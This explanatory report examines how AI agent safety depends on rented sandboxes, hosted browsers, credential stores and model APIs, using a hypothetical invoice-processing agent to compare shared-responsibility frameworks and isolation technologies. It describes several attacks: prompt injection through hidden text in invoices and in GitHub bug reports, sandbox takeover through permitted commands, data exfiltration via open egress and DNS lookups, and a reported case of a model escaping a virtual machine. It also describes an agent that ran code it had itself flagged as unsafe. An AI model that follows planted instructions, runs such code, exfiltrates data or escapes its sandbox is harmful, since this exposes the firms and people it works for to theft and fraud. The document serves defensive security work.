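# AI agent safety that depends on outside sandboxes, browser services and model APIs

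## Which parts of an agent's safety are run by other companies?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions through tools, such as running code or using websites. Many of the organisations that build and run agents (developers) rely on other companies (providers) for the systems their agents use. They send text to a model on a provider's servers, run the agent's code on rented computers, and often rent the web browser and password storage too. Each provider supplies part of what keeps the agent from doing harm. For example, one confines faulty code, and another keeps passwords away from the model. The developer has to make the whole agent safe but cannot fully inspect or control the parts it rents.

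A small firm that buys components from a few dozen suppliers might use an agent to read emailed invoices, write and run short Python programs to check them, log in to supplier websites to compare each invoice with the order, and prepare payments for an employee to release. The firm would write the agent's instructions and the code that connects these steps, but rent nearly everything else.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Cyber Security Centre with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a scenario in which a procurement agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, then alters contracts and approves payments. In the logs, these actions look like the work of a trusted agent. The agencies recommend using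 agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Letting an agent send payments goes beyond that advice, and even letting it draft them is close to the limit.

### Basic concepts

A tool is any function the model can call, such as "run this program" or "open this page". The model only produces text, and the developer's software turns some of that text into actions.

A sandbox is an environment where code can run without touching anything outside it. Containers and microVMs are two common ways to build one. A container shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with its host machine, so a flaw in that kernel can expose every container on the machine. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, code inside a microVM cannot reach the host's processes or files beyond its boundaries. An attacker inside one has to break through the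 virtual machine as well as the kernel.

Egress is network traffic that leaves a sandbox. An allowlist limits this traffic to listed destinations. A credential, such as a password, key or token, proves identity to a computer system.

Prompt injection is text in a web page, file or message that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. For example, a supplier's PDF might contain white text on a white page telling the agent to use a different bank account. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that language models are vulnerable because they predict the next token (a fragment of text) from all the text so far, and nothing inside them separates instructions from data. David C doubts that anyone will ever fix this completely, and advises developers not to give privileged tools to a model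 that processes email from strangers. The invoice agent conflicts with that advice because its job is to read outsiders' email and prepare payments.

Even if an agent's code can't escape its sandbox, it can read a password the developer left inside and, if outbound network access is open, send it out. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) points out that an agent inherits whatever credentials and network access exist where its code runs. Goel tested a small, undefended agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. It followed instructions hidden in files in nine runs out of ten and read secrets from its environment in all ten. Ten runs of a bare test agent on an older model are weak evidence of how often a real product would fail, but the same mechanism applies to real products.

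### Why firms rent

Isolating an agent's code is hard. smolagents, an open-source library from the AI company Hugging Face, includes a component that runs model-written Python on the developer's own machine and restricts which functions the code may use. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-542* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, reports that in version 1.14.0 an attacker could bypass those restrictions by using permitted modules to run any code on the host. The entry rates the flaw's severity 9.9 out of 10 and lists version 1.17.0 as the fix. Hugging Face's *Python code executors* says that this component "is not a security sandbox" and recommends remote sandboxes for untrusted code. The library has ready-made connections to the sandbox companies E2B, Modal and Blaxel.

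If Hugging Face's engineers could not confine Python by filtering it, a firm with one programmer probably can't either. Renting a sandbox can be safer for that firm than building one. This comparison slightly overstates the case for renting, because the firm could also install a ready-made microVM on its own server, though somebody would then have to patch that server for years.

Renting is also quick. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) announced built-in support for seven outside sandbox companies in OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, so developers don't have to build that support themselves. Piao, Min and colleagues (2025), in *AgentBay*, argue that nobody can afford to keep machines ready for every environment an agent might need, from Windows desktops to Android phones. They work for Alibaba Cloud and are describing its product, but for a small firm the point is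 hard to dispute.

LogRocket, a software company that compared 15 sandbox platforms on its blog, calculated the monthly cost of 30,000 five-minute sessions, each with two processors and 4 GB of memory, as about $36 on Modal, $276 on Vercel and $414 on E2B. Most of the difference comes from billing rules, because Modal charges almost nothing while a sandbox waits and E2B charges for every second that it exists. A firm that processes 2,000 invoices a month, at five minutes each, would use about 167 sandbox-hours. That would cost under $30 at E2B's hourly rates, although LogRocket also lists a $150 monthly minimum. Spheron, which itself sells computing power, estimates that for work that needs no graphics processors, renting from E2B is cheaper than hosting the same software until about 11,000 sandbox-hours a month, far more than the invoice firm would use.

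### The path of one invoice

When an invoice arrives, the firm's software sends its text and the firm's instructions to a model API, the interface through which a developer sends text to another company's model and receives its output. The provider is responsible for training the model to resist planted instructions and for screening requests for misuse. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes classifiers, programs separate from the developer's code, that can decline a request. The developer then receives a successful response with the stop reason "refusal" and usually a category, such as cyber or bio, so software that checks only for errors will miss the refusal.

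The developer can ask the API to retry a declined request on another model. In the default mode, Anthropic chooses that model, can change its choice, and may send later turns of the conversation to it for about an hour. The response includes the name of the model that answered, so developers who look at it can find out that a model they never tested has checked an invoice. The developer can also choose up to three fallback models.

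Next the model writes twenty lines of Python to check the totals and the tax. No human has reviewed this code, so it runs in a hosted sandbox, a rented, isolated computer that confines it. The sandbox provider controls the isolation and the firewall, while the firm sets the rules for outbound traffic. Every E2B sandbox has open internet access until the customer restricts it, according to E2B's *Internet access*. The right to change those rules can depend on the contract. For example, Daytona lets customers on Tiers 3 and 4 change the firewall of a running sandbox, according to its *Network Limits (Firewall)*. The firm can see its own rules and the code's output, but not the host machine.

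To read a PDF, the code needs a library, which the sandbox downloads from a package registry, a public store of ready-made code such as PyPI for Python. The registry should deliver the library exactly as its maintainers published it. But the maintainers can release a new version, the registry's operator can replace or remove files, and the sandbox provider decides which registries the sandbox can reach. Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* describes the company's own hosted sandbox, where a developer can pin a library to an exact version. If networking is restricted, the developer must also turn on a setting that permits package downloads. This setting gives the sandbox access to a list of hosts that Anthropic maintains and can change. The list includes GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket, where anyone can publish code, so a firm that needs only one PDF library also lets the sandbox download code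 from many strangers.

The agent now opens the supplier's website in a hosted browser, a web browser on a provider's servers that the agent operates remotely. If a page attacks the browser, it damages a disposable machine, not the firm's office network. Browserbase promises in *Enterprise security* to run each browser in its own virtual machine, destroy the machine after each session, and update Chrome automatically. The firm sees the pages its agent visits, along with logs and a video recording unless it turns them off.

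When an agent logs in to a website, a credential store can keep the password and fill it in, so the model never handles it. *Securing AI-driven browser workflows with Browserbase and 1Password* (1P_Blake, 2025) announced such a link between Browserbase and the password manager 1Password. A person authorises each use, so an unattended overnight run will stop at the login page. Keys for other services also need to be kept from the model. OpenAI advises developers to keep credentials out of any environment where model-written code runs, and E2B can add a secret to an outgoing request after the request has left the sandbox.

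This protection ends once the agent has logged in. In a related product, Anthropic's Claude signs in to websites from the user's own computer. 1Password guarantees the storage, approval and filling of credentials for that product, but "not the agent's behavior once a session exists". A misled agent that has logged in can download every past invoice without learning the password.

The other services run on a cloud, which provides the data centres and basic software and is responsible for keeping customers and sessions apart. *Using Lambda MicroVMs as a sandbox for Claude Managed Agents*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes an agent split between two companies. Anthropic runs the model and the loop that calls it, and AWS runs each session's tool calls in a separate microVM. These microVMs have public internet access by default. A customer with an AWS account can restrict the network,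 list its running machines and read their application logs. A firm that rents from a sandbox company, which in turn rents from a cloud, normally has no such account to inspect.

| Component | Safety job | Who can change it | What the developer can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model API | Resist planted instructions; decline misuse | Provider; developer picks the model and fallbacks | Output, refusal category, name of the model that answered |
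| Hosted sandbox | Confine unreviewed code; limit egress | Provider (isolation, firewall); developer (egress rules) | Its own rules and the code's output, not the host |
| Package registry | Deliver the published code unaltered | Library authors, registry operator; sandbox provider controls access | Version number, source code, known flaws |
| Hosted browser | Keep hostile pages on a disposable machine | Provider (isolation, Chrome updates); developer (recording) | Pages visited; logs and video if switched on |
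| Credential store | Keep passwords away from the model | Provider; developer decides who may approve | Approvals and usage history, not later misuse on the website |
| Underlying cloud | Separate customers and sessions | Cloud company; its direct customer sets the network rules | Logs and running machines with an account of its own, otherwise almost nothing |

The firm controls the last step, the draft payment in the accounting system, and decides that an employee must release it. Firms that buy a finished agent control less. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents' actions, lists ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot among the agents whose customers have no access to the network paths, the running code or the computers, and must trust the vendor to enforce any limits.

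### Promise, configuration and evidence

Suppose the firm's owner says the agent is safe because the sandbox cannot reach the internet. The owner might be relying on a promise (the provider's statement of what its service does), configuration (the settings the firm chose), or evidence (an observation by the firm or an outsider that the service behaves as promised). People easily confuse these three, and they fail in different ways.

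A customer can misconfigure these services without noticing, because defaults differ between services and even within one company. According to Anthropic's *Cloud sandbox reference*, sandboxes that a developer creates through the API start with unrestricted networking, while those from Claude Studio start with limited networking. Browserbase tells customers how to turn session recording off, but customers of Cloudflare's hosted browser have to turn it on, according to the company's *Session recording*. At E2B, an update to a running sandbox's network rules replaces the old rules instead of adding to them, so an empty update removes every restriction. A programmer who assumes that one provider works like another will eventually leave something open. The firm also should not count the model's good behavior as a safeguard, and Anthropic itself says that "Model behavior is not a security control".

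E2B's firewall has to accept a connection before it can check the destination, so a blocked connection may look open from inside the sandbox. A programmer who tests the allowlist just by opening a connection may wrongly conclude that it has failed. A reliable test is to wait for a reply from the destination.

Outsiders can check some of the security and performance claims that providers make. In *Securing Claude Managed Agents*, the security firm Pluto Security reports that Anthropic's network controls held up under testing but were off by default. It also found that the sandbox could reach destinations outside the developer's allowlist, because it needs a connection to Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* says Modal's sandboxes start in under a second, but LogRocket measured about 2.4 seconds from the request to the first completed command. LogRocket says this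 is because vendors often time machines that are already warm and close by.

The invoice firm can repeat such tests of start-up times and egress in an afternoon, but it has no comparable way to check that Browserbase destroyed last night's virtual machine, so it has to rely on Browserbase's promise.

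## How do cloud providers and customers divide responsibility, and does the division fit agents?

Businesses relied on rented computers they could not inspect long before agents existed, and cloud companies developed what the industry calls a shared responsibility model to divide the work of securing them. The provider secures the buildings, the machines and the software that isolates customers from one another, while the customer secures whatever it puts in the cloud.

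The division of responsibility depends on the kind of service. A customer that rents virtual machines (infrastructure as a service) must patch the operating system, configure the firewall and maintain any programs it installs. On a rented platform (platform as a service), the provider also runs the operating system, and the customer supplies its own code and data. With finished software, such as hosted email, the provider runs the program too, and the customer mainly decides who gets an account and what information goes in. According to Microsoft's *Shared responsibility in the cloud*, customers are always responsible for their data, endpoints (such as laptops and phones), accounts and access management.

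Each party is usually responsible for what it controls. Amazon can replace a faulty server, but it can't know that a customer's bookkeeper resigned on Friday and still has a password. Several divisions of responsibility apply to the invoice firm at once, because its model API and hosted sandbox are platforms while its password manager is finished software.

### The Capital One breach

In March 2019 Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, copied data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada from storage that the bank Capital One rented from AWS. The bank had misconfigured its web application firewall, a program that screens web traffic, so an outsider could make the rented machine it ran on send requests. Thompson made the machine query AWS's metadata service, an internal address where each rented machine can fetch temporary credentials. Those credentials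 let her list and read the bank's stored files, which is far more access than a firewall needs.

Capital One was responsible for both the firewall's settings and the excessive permissions. In August 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, fined Capital One $80 million, mainly for moving to the cloud without properly assessing the risks. No regulator fined AWS. Capital One later agreed to pay $190 million to settle a lawsuit by customers.

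AWS's systems had worked as designed, but the design made the theft easier because the metadata service answered any simple request from the machine without a further check. In October 2019 Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate whether Amazon had broken the law by not guarding against a well-known kind of attack. A month later AWS released a version of the service that requires a session token, which makes such attacks much harder, but customers had to opt in. Under the shared responsibility model, the customer paid for the breach, even though AWS could also have made it less likely.

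Prompt injection resembles this attack because an outsider's text causes a trusted machine to misuse its access. Capital One could have fixed its firewall by changing a setting, but no setting makes a language model immune to planted instructions, so the invoice firm can only limit what a misled agent can reach.

The cloud rule also assumes that customers know what they put on a rented machine, but nobody at the invoice firm has reviewed the Python that its agent runs there. Microsoft still applies the rule. It takes responsibility for the AI infrastructure, model hosting and its platform's built-in safeguards, and makes customers responsible for reducing the risk of prompt injection.

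### CoSAI's rule of one accountable party

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry group that includes Cisco, Meta, Anthropic and IBM. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), which its governing board approved on 26 May, divides an AI system into five layers:

- business and usage, which covers regulation, company policy and the people who use the system
- information, which covers the data that the system may use
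- the application
- the platform that hosts models and agents
- the model provider

CoSAI also defines eight roles. Five are suppliers: the model provider, the company that serves the model to customers, the AI platform provider, the data provider, and the agentic platform provider, which supplies the frameworks and runtime software that let agents plan and use tools. The other three are the application developer, the system's users, and the people who govern it inside an organisation. A company can hold more than one role. The central principle is that each activity should have exactly one accountable party, which answers for the result even if others do some of the work.

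In CoSAI's main example, an attacker uses prompt injection to get past the guardrails of a customer-service chatbot and extract personal data from a connected database. CoSAI describes the usual aftermath as a cycle of blame, in which the model provider points to the configuration, the cloud provider points to the customer, and the application team points to the model. The framework divides the failure among four parties instead:

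- The model provider answers for how easily the base model gives in to planted instructions, and for documenting its known weaknesses.
- The cloud or platform provider answers for the isolation that limits how far the damage can spread.
- The application developer answers for the guardrails, the checks on input and the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data.
- The organisation that deployed the chatbot answers for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could see and preparing for incidents.

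This improves on the cloud rule because each party answers for something it can change, the provider for the model it can retrain and the developer for the database it can disconnect. The shares are still uneven in practice because the developer's failure is much easier to prove, since the chatbot reached data that it should not have reached. No model is immune, so it is hard to say when a provider has failed in its duty, and a frank list of known weaknesses might satisfy much of that duty.

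For agents, it matters more who is responsible for tool execution. CoSAI gives agentic platform providers primary responsibility for safety controls around tool execution, and application developers a supporting responsibility. It also makes the platform providers responsible for sandboxing. The cloud rule would leave this work with the customer, who is normally responsible for whatever its own program does.

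Other parts of the framework undercut this. A table in its appendix makes the application developer accountable for safety systems, plugins and the security of integrations, and gives the agentic provider only a supporting role. Another passage makes the platform provider responsible for secure containers and the developer responsible for configuring them. A company such as E2B, which rents out sandboxes but doesn't supply the agent's planning software, could therefore count as either an agentic platform provider or an ordinary one, with different duties in each case.

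CoSAI's framework also drops the rule of one accountable party where it would be most useful. At levels 4 and 5, the highest on its autonomy scale of 0 to 5, people step in only for exceptions or look at the results afterwards, and the agentic provider and the developer share accountability for the agent's behavior. For applications built on a rented platform, another table marks retrieved documents, a main route for prompt injection, as "shared". Two companies could each cite the framework to show that the other was accountable, though this is a first version and later ones may fix these conflicts.

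### Agent 3SRM and AgentBay

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)*, released on 22 June 2026, starts from the alliance's existing list of 247 control objectives for AI systems. The list divides them among five roles in the supply chain: cloud service provider, model provider, orchestrated service provider, application provider and AI customer. The alliance considered this insufficient for agents, which work autonomously, keep memories, delegate to other agents and use other organisations' tools. Agent 3SRM maps the controls onto ten layers of an agent's architecture and identifies agent-specific gaps in responsibility.

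It also adds an "Agent Owner", who is ultimately accountable for everything the agent does and cannot delegate that accountability. If the agent passes work to a sub-agent, a chain of accountability must still lead back to the owner. CoSAI's framework has no equivalent role. It divides accountability by component and activity, so several companies can each be accountable for part of a harmful action while no one is accountable for all of it.

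Providers can take on less responsibility than either framework assigns them. For AgentBay, Alibaba Cloud's sandbox service, Piao and colleagues adapt the cloud industry's distinction between security *of* a system and security *in* it. Alibaba Cloud is responsible for security of the sandbox, meaning its integrity and isolation. The customer is responsible for security in the sandbox and for the agent that directs it, including the agent's logic, behavior patterns and resistance to prompt injection.

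Alibaba Cloud's responsibilities under this division are clear and achievable, but small. If a misled agent uses an open network connection to send a year of invoices to a stranger, the isolation has worked as intended and the provider has met its duty. The customer is responsible for the behavior of a model that a third company probably trained. CoSAI would expect the provider of the agent's platform to have safety controls on the action itself, but an industry framework can't bind a provider that hasn't agreed to it. The framework also leaves the consequences of a failure to regulation and contracts, so it doesn't settle who is legally liable.

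### Who supplies the sandbox?

All of these divisions depend on who runs the sandbox. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS, and concluded that only OpenAI offered its own sandbox while the others left customers to build one. If this were correct, a developer using Anthropic's or Google's services would have to provide the isolation as well as choose the settings.

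The companies' documentation contradicts this conclusion. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* describes a container that Anthropic runs without internet access. AWS's *Execute code and analyze data using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter* describes a managed sandbox for Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI Agent Engine Code Execution* describes a managed sandbox that works with any model, even if the agent runs elsewhere.

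Ansari's comparison also names the wrong OpenAI product, Sandbox Agents, which is a feature of the company's toolkit for building agents. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox clients*, those sandboxes run on the developer's own computer, in Docker, or with an outside company such as E2B, so OpenAI hosts none of them. OpenAI does host sandboxes through a separate product, the Agents API.

| Company | Network access in the sandbox it hosts | What the developer controls |
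|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (code execution tool) | None | Which files to upload; whether to reuse a container |
| OpenAI (Agents API) | Developer decides | Packages, files and network access |
| Google Cloud (Code Execution) | None | Input files and how long the sandbox keeps its state, but not which libraries it has |
| AWS (Code Interpreter) | Limited or public, as the developer chooses | Network mode and session settings |

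Ansari used copies of the documentation from 22 May 2026 and examined AWS in less detail than the others. Old copies explain only part of the error, since one version of Anthropic's tool dates from August 2025 and Ansari's own entry for Google lists usage limits for code-execution sandboxes. The comparison is correct about some tools, such as Anthropic's Bash tool, which lets a model issue commands but requires the customer to supply the sandbox. Ansari mistakenly applied this to the whole company, when it varies by product.

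The division of responsibility can change even within one product. In OpenAI's Agents API, a developer can select an OpenAI-hosted sandbox or connect another environment, and OpenAI's *Self-hosted sandboxes* lists a laptop as one option. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes a similar choice, in which Anthropic still runs the agent but the agent's tools, files and outbound traffic stay on the customer's infrastructure. A developer who switches to a laptop for convenience also becomes responsible for isolating the agent's code.

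What a customer must supply also depends on who sells the model. Anthropic's code execution tool is not available through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, so a firm that moves its Claude agent to either service loses the tool's sandbox and needs another.

Some agents use two sandboxes with different owners. Anthropic's current web search tools automatically turn on its hosted code execution. If the developer has already given the agent a command-line tool, the agent then has one environment run by Anthropic and another run by the developer. Anthropic warns that Claude can confuse them. Which company is responsible for isolating a particular piece of code depends on which tool the model uses, and the developer may not know which one it used until afterwards.

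### Who answers for the invoice agent?

Suppose the invoice firm uses Anthropic's model, rents a sandbox from E2B and writes its own code to connect them. CoSAI's framework would divide the main duties roughly as follows.

| Duty | Who answers for it under CoSAI's framework |
|---|---|
| Make the model resist instructions hidden in invoices | Anthropic |
| Keep the sandbox separate from other customers | E2B, with the cloud company beneath it |
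| Control tools that run inside the sandbox | E2B primarily, if it counts as an agentic platform provider; the firm in support |
| Control tools that run outside the sandbox, such as the one that drafts payments | The firm |
| Set the rules for outbound traffic | The firm |
| Decide which invoices and accounts the agent can see | The firm |
| Decide who must approve a payment, and build the approval step | The firm |

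The firm has most of the duties because it fills several of CoSAI's roles. It is the application developer and the organisation that uses the agent. It is also its own agentic platform provider for every tool outside the sandbox, because it wrote the code that turns the model's requests into actions. If it used Anthropic's managed agent service, Anthropic would take over much of that last role and the primary responsibility for safe tool execution.

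Under Agent 3SRM, the firm would most naturally be both the application provider and the AI customer. It would also be the obvious Agent Owner, since it built the agent and runs it for its own benefit. Its suppliers would still need to maintain their own controls, but the firm would be accountable for every action in the table.

Suppose a hidden instruction makes the agent put a criminal's bank account into a draft payment, and an employee releases the payment. Under CoSAI's framework, Anthropic is responsible for the model's weakness, and the firm is responsible for not checking the account number against its records and for an approval step that missed the change. Under Agent 3SRM, the firm is responsible for the whole payment, even if its suppliers helped cause it. The two frameworks would differ more if the firm rented a managed agent. Under CoSAI's framework, it could then assign the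 primary failure in tool execution to the provider, but under Agent 3SRM it would still be just as accountable as Agent Owner.

CoSAI's autonomy levels complicate this further, because the firm may have to classify one agent at two levels. The payment step is at level 2 because a person approves each action, and the developer is accountable at that level. If the agent also checks invoices overnight and alerts someone only about exceptions, that work looks more like level 4, where accountability is shared.

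CoSAI (2026) gives a similar example, in which a procurement agent negotiates contracts for a financial firm. The platform provider is responsible for the software that coordinates the agent's reasoning, the developer for limits on what the agent can agree to, and the firm for its business rules and for deciding when a person must step in. This division works for a company with separate teams. CoSAI's implementation plan runs for more than a year and includes a committee with an executive sponsor and a lead for each of the five layers. At the invoice firm, one programmer and the owner would have to fill all of these roles.

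A firm of that size is safer assuming that responsibility falls on the Agent Owner. This matches what AgentBay already expects of customers under its terms, and it doesn't depend on a supplier accepting the duties CoSAI assigned to it. The firm can still use CoSAI's layers to list questions to ask before signing a contract, starting with who is responsible for controls on tool execution.

### Can developers do what the frameworks ask?

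Making the developer accountable only helps if the developer can do the work. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that the companies that adapt models for particular uses are often smaller and less technically capable than those that train them. If any one party bears full responsibility, it must answer for things it doesn't know about or control.

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this concern. The IBM researchers attacked two proprietary agent products in authorised tests in 2025.

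One product was an assistant that diagnosed and fixed bugs in projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Someone without permission to change a project's code could file a bug report with instructions hidden in a link that had no visible text. The project's owner would see an ordinary report and tag it for the assistant, which would then read the hidden instructions. The developers had limited the assistant to a list of approved commands, but two of these, `sed` and `find`, can run other programs through obscure options. The testers used them to take control of the assistant's container from an outside server. From the container, they could reach cloud storage that contained copies of other projects.

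The other product let users design their own agents. It ran any Python code they supplied, did not restrict outbound traffic, and kept some data between sessions. When the testers asked for code that would give them remote control of the container, the model flagged it as potentially unsafe but ran it anyway. The platform had few restrictions because its developers assumed users would add safeguards before putting an agent into production.

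After the tests, Eykholt and colleagues asked the teams what protection they had relied on. The GitHub assistant's developers replied that users who tagged a report were "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". The researchers also found that the developers had trusted the existing cloud infrastructure because it had hosted ordinary programs before. Its monitoring did not flag the attack because the commands came from a trusted internal service rather than an outside address.

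Two products are too few to show how common these mistakes are. But both had gone through stricter development and review than a typical open-source project, and certainly stricter than the invoice firm could manage. Eykholt and colleagues conclude that securing agents now requires more expertise than typical developers have. They recommend ready-made, hardened sandboxes that a developer can add with a simple API call.

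The case for leaving duties with developers is that only they know what the agent is for. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that a model provider can't fully anticipate risks that arise only when someone combines its model with particular tools in a particular setting. An anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, similarly argues about privacy and security that the company deploying an AI system decides its purpose, chooses the vendors and their terms, and is the only one with a direct, continuing relationship with the users. This was one person's view, based on experience at such a company, not a finding of the study.

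Both arguments are right, but they apply to different duties. Isolating code is much the same job for an invoice agent as for a chess tutor, so a specialist can do it once for thousands of customers. *Regulating AI Agents* likewise argues that a model provider can block prohibited content more reliably than every developer could separately. A well-isolated hosted sandbox would have kept the testers of the GitHub assistant out of the company's internal storage, unless someone had put credentials for that storage in the sandbox. But no sandbox provider could have known whether a bug report justified a particular code change, or what the project's owner meant to approve by adding a tag.

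Permissions are harder to hand over. Eykholt and colleagues also examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant whose users can set permissions for the whole system, an agent, a session or a tool. The rules for which setting takes priority are complicated, and users can easily allow more than they intended. An automated audit may miss the mistake because the policy is valid, even though it isn't what the user wanted.

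The invoice firm should therefore rent isolation from a provider and keep control of permissions. It knows which supplier websites the agent needs, which accounts the agent should never see, and that someone should phone the supplier when a new bank account number appears. A provider can't write those rules, but it can choose the defaults that apply when the firm forgets to. Google's sandbox has no network access, so forgetting a rule there exposes nothing to the internet, while E2B allows access by default, so the same oversight would let a misled agent send the firm's invoices anywhere.

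## What does a hosted code sandbox guarantee?

A hosted sandbox has three boundaries, and it can enforce one while leaving another open, so a provider's description of it as "isolated" or "secure" may not cover all three. The compute boundary determines whether code can reach the host machine or another customer's sandbox. The network boundary determines where the code can send data. The authority boundary determines what the code can do with the credentials available to it, for example whether a storage key opens one folder or all of them.

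An attacker often has no reason to break the compute boundary. Planted code can send the firm's invoices to a stranger over an open connection without touching the host, so even a perfect virtual machine would not stop it. Writing for Vercel, a cloud company that rents out sandboxes, Tuttle (2026) argues in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* that isolating a process does not contain its consequences unless the sandbox also controls outbound traffic.

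Closing the network does not limit what code in the sandbox is authorized to do, either. If the sandbox can reach only the firm's own storage but holds a key that can delete files, planted code can erase the firm's records without sending any data outside. CoSAI discusses a gym reservation agent whose permissions limited which web service it could call, but not whose reservation it could act on. A firewall can't easily make that distinction, because requests about any member's reservation go to the same permitted address. In the Capital One breach, too, the attacker didn't have to break out of a virtual machine, because the firewall's credentials could read the bank's files.

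### Containers, gVisor and microVMs

The strength of the compute boundary depends mainly on which kernel handles the code's system calls, the requests a program must make to open a file or send data. A flaw in how the kernel handles one of these calls can give the program control of the machine.

In a container, a program's requests to the operating system go straight to the host's kernel. gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts a substitute kernel between the program and the host's kernel. The substitute runs as an ordinary program, handles most requests itself, and makes only a limited set of requests to the host's kernel. Firecracker, which Amazon built for its own cloud and released as open source, starts a microVM, a lightweight virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. The processor's virtualization features keep the microVM's memory separate from the host's, and the code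 inside sees only a few simulated devices, such as a disk and a network card. On the host, Firecracker relies on KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines.

| Technology | Kernel that handles the code's requests | What an attacker must defeat to reach the host | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's | The host's kernel | One kernel flaw can expose every container on the machine |
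| gVisor | A substitute that runs as an ordinary program | The substitute, then the host's kernel through a narrow opening | Programs that make many system calls run slower, and some don't run at all |
| Firecracker microVM | Its own Linux kernel | Firecracker, KVM or another part of the host's kernel that serves the microVM | Each sandbox needs memory and start-up time for its own kernel |

Willison (2026) recommends a guide by Luis Cardoso that makes the same distinctions and also covers WebAssembly and isolates, which confine a program inside a language runtime. Both start quickly, but a lot of ordinary software won't run in them unchanged.

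Many providers have adopted microVMs. Vercel (2026) calls them the standard way to run untrusted code for agents. *Inside Replit's New Sandbox Engine, Part 1* (Abdulhussein, 2026) describes how Replit, a browser-based service for building software, rebuilt its sandboxes around microVMs to get stronger isolation for hundreds of millions of projects.

Virtual machines have flaws too. Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (July 2026) reported a flaw in KVM that let an untrusted virtual machine take full control of its host, on both AMD and Intel processors. Schneier's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) quotes an account of a test by the security firm Trail of Bits in which the model GPT 5.6-Cyber escaped from an off-the-shelf virtual machine often enough to remove the tester's doubts. The tester blamed the number of features an agent can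 attack, including harmless-looking ones such as a display.

Firecracker has no display and few other devices, so the Trail of Bits result doesn't apply directly to a well-run hosted sandbox. Flaws in KVM are more worrying there because Firecracker depends on it. A customer can't patch the provider's host machines and usually can't see whether the provider has.

### AgentCore's Sandbox mode

AWS's Code Interpreter, the hosted sandbox in its AgentCore service, has three network modes. Public mode allows access to the whole internet. VPC mode connects the sandbox to a private network that the customer configures. Sandbox mode needs almost no configuration, but it still allowed name lookups, the requests a program makes to find a website's numeric address, and these could carry data out. AWS originally advertised this mode as "complete isolation with no external access", according to BeyondTrust's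 *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026).

BeyondTrust, a security company, lists the dates:

- **1 September 2025:** BeyondTrust reported the problem to AWS, which reproduced it three days later.
- **1 November 2025:** AWS deployed a fix.
- **17 November 2025:** AWS told BeyondTrust that it had withdrawn the fix because of "other factors" and was working on a sturdier one.
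- **23 December 2025:** AWS said that it would not fix the product and would change the documentation instead.
- **16 March 2026:** BeyondTrust published its findings.
- **15 April 2026:** AWS closed the route.

AWS left the problem open for six and a half months before BeyondTrust published its findings, then repaired it within 30 days of publication. Publicity probably helped, although AWS may already have been working on the repair.

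AWS defended the original behavior in a public statement, saying its services were operating as expected. It said Sandbox mode gives network access only to its storage service, S3, and the sandbox needs name lookups to use S3. It advised customers who want complete isolation to choose VPC mode. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* also reports that AWS considered the behavior intended.

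This defence is partly reasonable, because a sandbox has to look up S3's address to use it. But a customer who reads "no external access" has no reason to ask about name lookups, and the defence doesn't explain why lookups for every other address had to work. Sonrai Security's *Global S3* confirms that since the repair, the sandbox can look up S3 addresses but not others, so AWS was able to keep the feature and close the gap. AWS had also scored the problem's severity at 7.5 out of 10 on 30 December, a week after deciding against a fix, and such a high score is hard to reconcile with the claim that the product was working as intended.

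AWS's *Resource management* now describes Sandbox mode as providing "limited external network access to AWS services". This is accurate, but a firm that built its agent in October 2025 would have had to reread the page to learn that it had less protection than it thought. AWS also offers an automated check, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, which tests whether a Code Interpreter uses a private network. Code Interpreters in Sandbox mode fail this check, as do those in Public mode.

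How much an attacker could steal depended on the authority boundary. In AWS, a Code Interpreter can have a role, which is a set of permissions that a program can take on. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the default role that AWS's starter toolkit for AgentCore creates can include full access to the customer's DynamoDB databases and to every password and key in Secrets Manager, as well as permission to read all of the customer's S3 storage. An agent that adds up invoices needs none of this access. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the toolkit's automatically created roles granted permissions across the whole account instead of for particular resources, a problem it named "Agent God Mode".

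AWS warns in *runtime permissions* that the broad policies its AgentCore command-line tool creates are for development and testing, and are not suitable for production. A large company may have a security team that reads this and writes a narrower role, but the invoice firm's programmer is more likely to keep the default role once the agent works.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. In AgentCore, the open name lookups made a leak more likely, and the default role's permissions determined whether the leak would contain one spreadsheet or every secret in the account. Even a customer who knew nothing about name lookups could have reduced the damage by giving the sandbox a role with almost no permissions.

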